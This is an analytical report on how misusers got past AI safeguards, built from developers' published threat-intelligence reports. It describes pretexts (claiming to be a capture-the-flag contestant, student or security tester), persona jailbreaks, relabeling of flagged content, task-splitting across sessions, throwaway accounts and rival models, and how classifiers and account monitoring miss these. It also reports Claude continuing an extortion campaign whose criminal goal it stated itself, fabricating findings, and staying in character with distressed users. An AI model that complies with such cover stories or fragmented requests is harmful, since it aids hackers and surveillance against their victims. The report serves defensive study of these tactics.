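# Task-splitting and role-play pretexts in real-world AI misuse reported by AI developers

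## What AI developers' misuse reports are and what they can show

An AI developer's threat-intelligence report is its published account of misuse that it found on its own service and acted against. Three companies publish series of these reports: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The people in the reports range from government hackers and spyware vendors to romance scammers, and they mostly used ordinary commercial products.

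Developers train their models to refuse such people, so a misuser often has to make a harmful request look like something else. Some users gave a false, harmless-sounding purpose. Others split a harmful project into parts that each looked ordinary. Both tricks exploit the fact that a safeguard judging a single request has no other information to use. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) opens by saying that much of the discussion of attackers and AI rests on theoretical research, which may not match what attackers do. Threat-intelligence reports are the main public record of what they do, but these reports have some unusual properties as evidence.

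### How a developer checks a request

The first check is the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives questions about producing biological or chemical weapons as an example. The second check is a set of classifiers, separate automated filters that label requests or answers as allowed or not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of harm. When one flags something, Anthropic can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

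A per-request safeguard is a model refusal or filter block that depends on a single request or exchange. These decisions can look arbitrary from outside. In one case reported by Google, a government-backed hacker gave Gemini a publicly available jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model ignore its training) along with some coding tasks. Gemini supplied a script for converting text from one encoding to another, but then refused to supply the same script in a different programming language.

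Later review covers more material. Account-level monitoring combines signals over time from one account or a group of linked accounts. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes each interaction, then analyzes the summaries together to find behavior that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Reviewing conversations together can also reveal mistaken flags. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons during a period of news from the Middle East. Reviewing several of the flagged conversations together showed that the users were discussing current events. If the review confirms a problem, staff can warn the user or close the account.

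How much a reviewer can see depends partly on the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log a business customer's prompts for human review only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Under that process, if the classifier detects nothing suspicious, human reviewers have no prompts to read. Google logs more for some newer models. These include certain Anthropic and OpenAI models that it hosts, for which it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

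### Pretext, role-play and task-splitting

A pretext is a false claim about who the user is or what the work is for, made so that a request looks acceptable. For example, a student might get a chatbot to do her homework by saying she is a teacher preparing an answer key.

In role-play, the user instructs the model to act as a certain character or professional. For example, someone nervous about a job interview might ask the model to play a stern interviewer. That request deceives nobody, but role-play can also hide the user's purpose.

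Task-splitting means dividing a harmful project into parts that each look harmless on their own, and spreading them across requests, sessions, accounts or models. Someone planning a surprise party does a harmless version of this when they ask a cousin for old photographs, a neighbor for folding chairs, and a colleague for the guest of honor's Saturday plans, without telling any of them enough to give the party away.

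All three are hard to police because much of what attackers ask for is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so content alone does not reveal intent. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) acknowledges that the prompts of a hacker who posed as a contestant in a cybersecurity competition would have been benign if a real contestant had sent them.

### The three series

Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had become the first AI research lab to publish such reports a year earlier. They listed the harms of concern as surveillance and coercion by authoritarian states, child exploitation, covert influence operations, scams, spam and hacking, and presented their case studies as examples of the types of threat OpenAI has disrupted. Another report followed in October 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026),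 published that February, stressed that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The August report, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), contains ten case studies, including one on North Korean remote workers and one on a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude in a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. The November report concerns a single campaign. The September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is far broader, covering activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is the copying of a model's abilities into another model. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical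 misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

Google's reports come from its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks government hackers. For the January 2025 report, analysts matched groups they already followed to activity on the Gemini web application, then examined those groups' prompts using human review and AI-assisted analysis. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the work took place over the course of 2024. This method finds many routine uses that a collection of highlights would leave out, such as debugging, translation, and questions about publicly known software flaws, but it misses anyone Google was not already following.

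Because of that difference, comparing the two series can't establish a trend. In January 2025 Google found only basic, unsuccessful attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards, and no novel capabilities, while Anthropic's later reports describe many elaborate operations. Some of the contrast must be real change, since models improved a great deal in between, but some of it arises because Google surveyed known groups and Anthropic selected the most striking cases.

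Google's later reports, titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, draw on more than Gemini. The November 2025 edition added malware that queries AI models while it runs, including other companies' models. The February 2026 edition covers the last quarter of 2025. The May 2026 edition also uses casework from Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, which investigates break-ins from the victim's side. CyberInsider reports that the September 2026 edition does too, and highlights the case of a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a mass credential theft in under six hours. The November 2026 edition covers both Gemini and non-Google tools.

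### GTG-1002, the reference case

The best-known campaign in any of these reports combined a pretext with task-splitting. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002, using the Generative Threat Group (GTG) label it gives to groups it has observed misusing AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The framework broke each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude, and each job appeared legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter summary, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm.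 Both are pretexts, but only the second involves role-play, and without the prompts an outsider cannot tell which one happened, or whether both did. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. Anthropic eventually detected the operation through its sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The September 2026 report briefly mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is apparently the same group, since the other labels in that report also have five digits.

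### How far the evidence goes

A developer sees what the user typed and what the model answered, but often cannot see what the user did next. Anthropic says it loses visibility into influence operations once they go live, and then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. Sometimes this is enough to trace the model's output. Anthropic's investigators found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. In another case, involving a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, the operators' dashboard showed views and likes in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not independently check the figure. Some operators also move between models, as OpenAI found, so one company may have only part of the conversation.

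Outside investigators, by contrast, can find the malware, the stolen files and the victims, but seldom the chat. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of a technique for stealing data and delivering malware that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor. The account is good corroboration of the technique, but it does not show what the hackers told Claude. It is hard even to establish from outside that an attacker used a language model. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the security firm Volexity, which concluded with high confidence that one group had used one, but only by combining the group's nonsensical decisions with the pace and variety of its campaign, none of which was conclusive alone.

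The chats themselves would be the best evidence of pretexts and task-splitting, but readers mostly have to rely on the developer's description of them. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic labeled its exhibits "simulated", including the instruction file in which GTG-2002 kept a cover story. These are reconstructions, with bracketed descriptions in place of much of the text. There is a decent reason to withhold the originals, since working prompts would help other attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how persuasive the cover story was or how suspicious a model should have been.

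Selection is a bigger problem, at least for learning how well the tactics work, because the reports include only cases that somebody noticed. A pretext that worked perfectly would look in the logs like a professional's honest question, so there would be no case study about it. People who gave up after the model refused are also unlikely to appear in a list of notable cases. A report can therefore establish that a tactic exists and that it got past a safeguard on a particular occasion, but not how often it succeeds.

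The people who get caught may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that a Chinese state group had little reason to use a closely watched American model when it had private ones available, and suspected that GTG-1002 wanted to be seen. That is speculation, but even if it is wrong, those caught may be unusual because careful attackers can run open models on their own machines, where no developer is watching.

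The developer also decides what counts as misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report says its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, though the company grants that such work could lead to better vaccines. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, quotes Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who finds it uncomfortable that companies make such judgments for society without democratic oversight.

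Developers also have a financial interest in how their reports are received. Anthropic was planning an initial public offering when it published that report. On the day of its November 2026 tracker, Google published a companion piece, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the threat together with a Google security product. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, accused Anthropic of using the GTG-1002 report to frighten people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the same report a "marketing stunt". But developers also have a commercial reason not to publish these cases, which show that criminals got their products to work for them. heise online's *Threat report* had praised the August 2025 report for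 being specific about real events where other AI companies stay vague.

The most useful criticism of the GTG-1002 report was that it lacked detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organizations can use to check whether the same attacker has hit them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted prompts, code samples and failures as well. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners and did not want to make them public. The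 day after publication, Anthropic had to correct its summary, which had said the attack ran at thousands of requests per second, an error outsiders had no data to detect. The attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Anthropic had changed its practice by September 2026. Its report that month includes indicators for many of the cases, such as network addresses, domains and social media accounts. The Associated Press noted that it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. These additions address much of Beaumont's complaint.

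TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats a remark about GTG-1002 by Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic's answer is, in effect, that the attackers gave the model a cover story and split the work into small tasks. A list of network addresses can help a company find out whether it was a victim, but to test Anthropic's answer a researcher would need the prompts, in order, with the model's replies.

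## Cases in which users gave a false purpose or assigned the model a role

### A cover story in an instruction file

GTG-2002, a criminal described in Anthropic's August 2025 report, used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The method is called "vibe hacking" because the criminal left much of the hands-on work, and many of the decisions, to a coding agent. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, then wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000.

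Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions, which programmers normally use to set their working preferences. GTG-2002 filled this file with attack methods and rules for choosing targets, along with a claim that the work was network security testing under official support contracts. Companies do hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and the technical steps look much like a criminal's. Because Claude had the file as background in every session, GTG-2002 didn't have to keep repeating the claim.

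The exhibits make it hard to believe that Claude complied only because the cover story fooled it. They include simulated versions of the summaries Claude Code produced during the work. One lists the user's requests, which include turning access into money through cryptocurrency or the black market and setting up anonymous channels for extortion. Another gives the main job as a security assessment of a government financial institution and, on the next line, gives the ultimate goal as extortion, which no legitimate tester would have. If the real summaries resembled these, Claude stated both the pretext and the criminal goal in its own text and kept working.

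It's unclear how much the cover story contributed, because Anthropic doesn't report any refusals by Claude before the criminal added it. The story may have made the early technical steps look acceptable, and Claude may then have continued because it had already started. It may also have made no difference. One exhibit includes a bracketed note that the criminal bypassed safety measures and disabled confirmations, but it doesn't explain how. The exhibits are reconstructions, so some of their blunt wording could be Anthropic's.

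Anthropic also describes no task-splitting by GTG-2002, unlike in its account of GTG-1002. GTG-2002 used a pretext but apparently also said what the money was for, so the case is poor evidence that a pretext works by hiding what the user wants.

### Contestants and students

Google's November 2025 report describes how Gemini responded to a China-linked hacker before and after the hacker gave a false purpose, a comparison that is not available for GTG-2002. The hacker first asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking contest in which players typically attack practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. Gemini then gave information that could help someone exploit the system.

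The hacker seems to have learned from this. Many later requests opened with the same claim, which the hacker used to get help with phishing, attacks on particular software and email services, and web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server). Google doesn't say how many requests there were or how long this went on.

This case is about as close as the public record comes to an experiment on pretexts, because the same user asked the same model for help with the same system and got a different answer after changing the story. The comparison is rough, though, since Google didn't publish the two requests in full and the hacker may have changed more than the story. Gemini's refusals could also be erratic without any pretext, as when it supplied a script in one programming language and refused to supply it in another. The hacker kept using the claim, which suggests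 that it helped more than once, but that is evidence about what the hacker believed, not about whether the claim worked.

The contest story also fits the requests about finding server vulnerabilities better than those about phishing. Contestants do look for such vulnerabilities, but these contests seldom involve deceiving real people, as phishing does, so the phishing requests might have made a suspicious reader doubt the story.

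In the same report, an Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros or MUDDYCOAST, also known as MuddyWater, used similar pretexts. The group had previously relied on public hacking tools and was now trying to develop its own malware. When Gemini's safety responses hindered this work, its members sometimes claimed to be a student working on a final university project and sometimes claimed to be writing a paper or an "international article" on cybersecurity. Google calls these pretexts plausible but doesn't say which of them worked, if any did.

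The group then asked Gemini for help with a script for receiving and running encrypted commands, and left the domain of its command server and the encryption key in the code. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. A user can easily invent a university project, but still has to share working code to get help with it. A more careful group would have removed those details first, so Google can't count on this happening again.

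### Security experts

Google's 2026 reports contain more claims of this kind, but much less information about whether they worked.

In the February edition, Google reports that APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher trying out a tool that connects AI models to hacking software. The group also gave Gemini the persona of a cybersecurity expert and directed it to analyze the results of attack tests against specific targets in the United States. Google says this blurs the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. A legitimate tester would also name real targets, because testers work for real clients, so naming one doesn't by itself show that a request is malicious.

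Google doesn't say whether Gemini had refused APT31 before the group adopted the story, or how much useful material the group got. It says only that the activities in that part of the report, which covers several groups, triggered Gemini's safety responses. Gemini didn't comply when UNC795, another Chinese group in that part, tried to create capabilities that break Google's policies. Google mentions no pretext in that case, so it doesn't show that pretexts had stopped working.

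In May, Google reported that a group called UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in the security of compiled programs, a technique Google calls "persona-driven jailbreaking". The group was looking for flaws in devices such as routers.

*Mark of the Prompt*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that to call this jailbreaking, Google would have to show that Gemini refuses the same request without the persona, which Google never does. It adds that the claim to be a security expert may have been accurate, since government hackers are often skilled researchers. The first point is correct and applies equally to APT31. The second is slightly inaccurate because in the sample Google published, the expert role is given to Gemini, not the user. The user claims only to be researching a device, which was true, so Google has, if anything, even less basis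 for calling the claim false.

People may also use expert personas to get better answers. The same Google report describes hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude, built from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, that improves the model's analysis by steering it to approach code like a seasoned expert. Telling a model that it is a senior auditor may be a simpler attempt at the same thing, and Google's evidence is not enough to distinguish that motive from a wish to get past the safeguards.

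Software can also assign a model a role. The Android malware PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a fixed prompt that gives the model a harmless persona and asks it to work out the positions of items on the phone's screen, so that the malware can tap and swipe by itself. Google says the persona is there to bypass safety filters. The malware's developer probably intended that, but again Google doesn't show that Gemini would have refused without the persona, and a request for screen positions looks fairly innocent without one.

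These reports show that hackers were still using personas and researcher stories in late 2025 and into 2026. They contain no other case like the capture-the-flag one, in which the model refused, then helped once the user added a story. By November 2026, Google said attackers were increasingly moving "beyond basic prompting" to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Attackers could easily keep using cover stories in such frameworks, since GTG-2002 had already put one in a file for an agent to read.

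### New words for the same request

Some users didn't bother with a story. When Claude objected, they changed the description of what they wanted.

The clearest example is a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic labels GTG-04001. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to help run a local radio station as an outlet for pro-Russian material. Claude drew up contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, a scoring system for journalists' articles, and a three-strike dismissal process. The operators then used the scoring system to rate staff and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring.

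That worked on a personnel form, but Claude refused a more dangerous request from the same operator. The operator wanted it to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. After the refusal, the operator switched to attributing material to anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude produced after that, so it's unclear how much of the original aim the operator achieved.

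The operators of GTG-84005, the election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, presented it as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, while using it to run about a thousand fake accounts on X. They also used Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. Anthropic says that each time, the operators negotiated "sanitized wording" and kept building toward the same capability. It describes some of Claude's responses as partial refusals, which may have shown the operators which words to avoid.

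Users may not need to reword a request that the model has refused. In a Chinese surveillance case, GTG-14021, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic says that further prompting overcame the refusal, and Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user described the task differently or just asked again.

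A user's description of the work can also be partly true, which makes it harder to object to. Anthropic investigated a service that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to AI models. Its developer had Claude write much of the code to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, bypassing Claude's safeguards, and presented the work as a fix for over-refusal. AI models do sometimes refuse reasonable scientific questions, and many honest developers complain about it.

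### A false employer

GTG-17001, a user based in China, falsely claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defense sector while using Claude to work on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer that hoped to sell to the Chinese navy, though it couldn't tie the activity to a particular organization.

The user's requests made this disguise very unconvincing. The user wanted a specification in Chinese, written to win the approval of a Chinese defense manufacturer, and a Chinese-language technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude also compared the user's system with American ones and wrote a Chinese-language briefing on US Navy equipment. A US defense firm might want one of these documents, but it is unlikely to want all of them.

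The purpose of the claim is also unclear. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits weapons design and development, so being an American manufacturer wouldn't obviously have made the work acceptable. The claim may have been more useful for hiding the user's location, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude relied on the claim.

The same user also gave Claude the role of a hostile expert reviewer. Claude criticized each draft of the proposal in character, and the user then revised it. This role-play sped up the review of a weapons proposal, though it involved no deception.

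### Companions who didn't exist

GTG-15001, a network of more than 20 dating apps, relied mainly on role-play. A China-based studio advertised the apps as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, with Claude handling roughly 2.36 million messages. Messaging used up a quota, which people paid to refill with in-app coins.

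The studio also recruited real people and mixed them in with the personas, about one for every three. These recruits made the apps look genuine by making live video calls and following users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do. Another company's model suggested replies for them to send, so some of their messages also came from AI.

The exchanges looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where many users know they are chatting with an AI character and the developer also tells the model to stay in character. The studio instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos and video calls. These instructions were suspicious but didn't prove fraud, because that depended on what users believed, which in turn depended on the advertising. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any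 exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

The network did a second kind of harm, which Claude's reasoning identified in a small number of the sampled cases, including exchanges where people disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude kept answering in character anyway. A distressed person might need something other than a flirtatious stranger, and Claude didn't need to know about the advertising to see that. Anthropic's point about the hidden fraud is fair, but it doesn't excuse these replies.

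### Role-play that states the purpose

Other users assigned Claude a role that described the objectionable work quite accurately. In GTG-14022, a China-based operation told Claude to act as a senior analyst of public opinion working for the Chinese government. It had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings for officials. The briefings scored each item for political sensitivity and catalogued dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Some recommended enforcement actions that only a government could take. Anthropic has medium confidence that the user was a contractor with government clients, which would make the assigned role largely accurate.

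In this case, Claude had been told whom the work was for, and the briefings made clear what sort of work it was. Anthropic reports no refusals. Claude failed to judge an evident purpose correctly, so being better at detecting false stories would not have helped.

It is fairly common for users to assign the model a role that reflects their real purpose. In the GTG-14021 case, a state security bureau wrote a staff manual that included instructions for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. In GTG-84002, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a standing file that set out a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file stated the user's actual plan, whereas the same kind of file in GTG-2002 contained a cover story. PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google found in June 2025,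 prompted Gemini to act as an expert in disguising code.

Sometimes users openly instructed the model to impersonate someone in order to deceive other people. In an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group, GTG-84006, the operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and told an AI agent that it was now that person. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware of the impersonation.

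Claude did sometimes refuse when users were open about their purpose. It declined requests for covert interrogation from GTG-14010, a Chinese operation recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria, even though it had agreed to play an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the operation's deceptive messages. It also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units (GTG-34007), but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance software. Such users have an incentive to ask for the software without saying what it's for.

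### What was false in each case

The main cases differ in what the user misrepresented, and in whether the developer reports that the misrepresentation got past a refusal.

| Case | What the user told the model | What was false | Did it get past a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | The work was security testing under contract | Authorization | No refusal reported |
| Capture-the-flag hacker | The user was a contestant | Identity and purpose | Yes |
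| MUDDYCOAST | The user was a student or an author | Identity and purpose | Gemini refused at first; later result unclear |
| APT31 | The user was a researcher trying out a tool | Purpose, perhaps identity | Unclear |
| UNC2814 | The model was a security expert | Perhaps nothing | No earlier refusal reported |
| GTG-04001 | The political scoring had a neutral name | Label | Claude objected; the scoring continued |
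| GTG-84005 | The work had a milder description | Label | Partly; the building continued |
| GTG-17001 | The user was a US defense manufacturer | Identity | Unclear |
| GTG-15001 | The model was a companion character | Purpose, by omission | No refusal reported |
| GTG-14022 | The model was a Chinese government analyst | Nothing | No refusal reported |

Each kind of false claim takes different information to expose. A claim of authorization is the easiest to check in principle, because a security tester's client can confirm whether it signed a contract, but the model can't contact the client. Evidence outside the conversation, such as where the user connects from and how they pay, can help check a claim of identity, although GTG-17001's documents contradicted the claim without such evidence. Purpose is much harder to check, because a developer could confirm that someone is enrolled at a university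 and still not know what they plan to do with the code.

A false label should be the easiest pretext for the model to detect, because the request contains all the information it needs. GTG-04001's scoring system kept the same political weighting under its new name, and Claude had already detected that weighting once.

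## Cases in which users split the work across requests, accounts or models

A user who splits a project can leave the incriminating part out of the conversation, whereas relabeling a request still leaves its content for the model to read. The user may not have to lie, because they can truthfully ask for a login page without saying what it is for.

How a user splits the work determines who could have seen the whole project. If the user spreads it over several sessions in one account, the developer has every part, even if the model processed only one at a time. If the user opens new accounts, the developer has to link them before it can see the whole project. If the user takes part of the work to another company's model, neither company has all of it.

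### Requests and sessions

GTG-30006, an Iranian actor in Anthropic's September 2026 report, used Claude to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. The pages posed as tools for getting around censorship or as a fictitious Farsi news brand, and were designed to deliver malicious content only to visitors with Iranian internet addresses. Anthropic says the actor split these projects into web-development requests that were each benign.

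Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards performed "less consistently" when the actor split the work across later, smaller sessions. This is the closest any case in these reports comes to measuring task-splitting, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so "less consistently" could mean 80 percent or 10 percent. It also doesn't say how many openly malicious requests there were, so nine out of ten could describe exactly ten requests or several hundred.

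The comparison would be hard to interpret even with both refusal rates. Claude should refuse requests for web pages less often than requests for malware, and if the fragments really were benign, Anthropic wants Claude to answer such requests from its other customers. Calling the safeguards inconsistent suggests that they should have caught some of the fragments, and what the actor obtained supports this. Showing different pages to visitors from different countries is ordinary web work, but a copy of an antivirus company's login page that forwards passwords to a chat app is harder to explain. The same actor also used Claude to build a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that program came from fragments and how much from direct requests that Claude failed to refuse.

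OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who also met refusals from ChatGPT when asking directly for malicious content, such as keyloggers, and so typically asked for "building-block code" instead. These components could, for example, read the passwords stored in a browser or make a program harder for antivirus software to recognize. OpenAI says that they weren't inherently malicious and that the developer then "likely" assembled them into something malicious. OpenAI couldn't see the assembly, but it did see the accounts post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups, which makes the inference fairly safe.

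It's less clear that the developer was trying to hide the whole project from OpenAI. Programmers write most software one component at a time anyway, and this one used only a few accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. Splitting the work this way also takes skill, because someone has to know which parts the program needs and fit them together. OpenAI notes that many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, and found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources. A novice who met the same refusals might not have known what to ask for next.

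Anthropic reported that GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programs, used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software, which steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight. The programs covered a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group hid its goals and the products the software was for, and it split the work over multiple sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. This tactic suits guidance work because people who build hobby drones also adapt open-source autopilots and tune control settings.

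Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and Anthropic again gives no numbers. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic doesn't say how the group described the failure, or whether Claude helped. By the time of the bans, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

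The same group also divided work among several instances of Claude running at once. One wrote code, one did research, and one reviewed the first one's code. This division had nothing to do with hiding the work, and a legitimate engineering team might use it too.

Anthropic says the actors in all four of its weapons-development cases split their work across many sessions to conceal the nature of their programs. It gives details only for GTG-87001. In two of the other cases, it's hard to see what the splitting could have hidden for long. GTG-27005, a team of Russian freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones whose list of possible targets included a "person" category. GTG-17002, a Chinese military researcher, built a program for planning attacks on air defenses and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Long software projects normally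 run over many sessions, so the number of sessions is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's inference is reasonable for GTG-87001 because the group was also hiding what the software was for.

### Accounts

In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a Russian-speaking developer whose malware, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, was hidden in a copy of a popular aiming tool for video games. The developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned that account and opened another. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were.

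Some of these conversations would have looked suspicious to any reader. In one, the developer wanted a program to exempt itself from antivirus scans. In another, the developer was fixing the feature that sent an alert when the malware infected a new victim. OpenAI reports no refusals and no cover story. The throwaway accounts therefore seem intended more to evade account-level monitoring, by limiting each account to one conversation, than to get past the model.

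Users who start afresh in a new account also have to supply the background again, because the model has no record of the project. When ScopeCreep crashed, its developer pasted the code and the error report into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the tools and the live servers that controlled them. OpenAI banned the accounts and got the malicious download removed while the campaign appeared to be in its early stages. It saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

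OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a more ambiguous case, a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to stick to one kind of work, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. Many were active in the same narrow periods. The activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that other researchers had described, and was consistent with what is known of North Korean hackers, although OpenAI couldn't itself attribute it to them. Somebody may have kept the accounts separate so that none would reveal the whole operation, or the members of a team of specialists may each have had their own login. OpenAI doesn't say which it thinks is more likely.

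Some users work through many accounts without splitting the task, because each account does the whole job. GTG-54006, a single person in Bangladesh who produced fake news in support of the Awami League party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection. Every batch was complete, with 15 headlines and three invented stories, and the program that requested them was called "fake_news_3.py". Google also describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through them to get around usage limits and exploit free trials. GTG-30006 may have had a similar reason for using free accounts in 16 separate organizations, each with one operator. Anthropic says this actor fragmented the work, but doesn't say whether different accounts held different fragments.

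### Models

A user who gets a refusal from one company can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered five of the six themes in the original plan, including immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs.

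OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag on several sites, next to memes that didn't appear to come from its models. Hardly anyone had seen them, and the most popular of the YouTube videos had four views.

The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it's uncertain whether another model took over the planning. According to the user's reports, police teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The reports also mentioned 300 human operators in that province, who could have finished the plan without AI. The user wasn't hiding much from OpenAI, since they brought the results back to the account that had received the refusal.

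OpenAI's follow-up report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), described two more Chinese operations. Both had used ChatGPT, even though the strategy in the earlier case favored Chinese models that run locally, and OpenAI said it could not determine why. One user asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. In effect, ChatGPT split the task itself and answered only the less harmful part. That is a sensible response if the user has no other source of help, but it is much less of an obstacle if another model will explain how to collect the data.

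The covert service for biologists automated this kind of shopping around. Anthropic came across the service in May 2026, after its classifier blocked the grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic decided to investigate even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application.

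Dozens of life scientists used the service. Its developers disguised where the traffic came from and sent it through an arrangement under which nobody retained the content. They knew their customers disliked being blocked, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor or say how the competitor's model responded.

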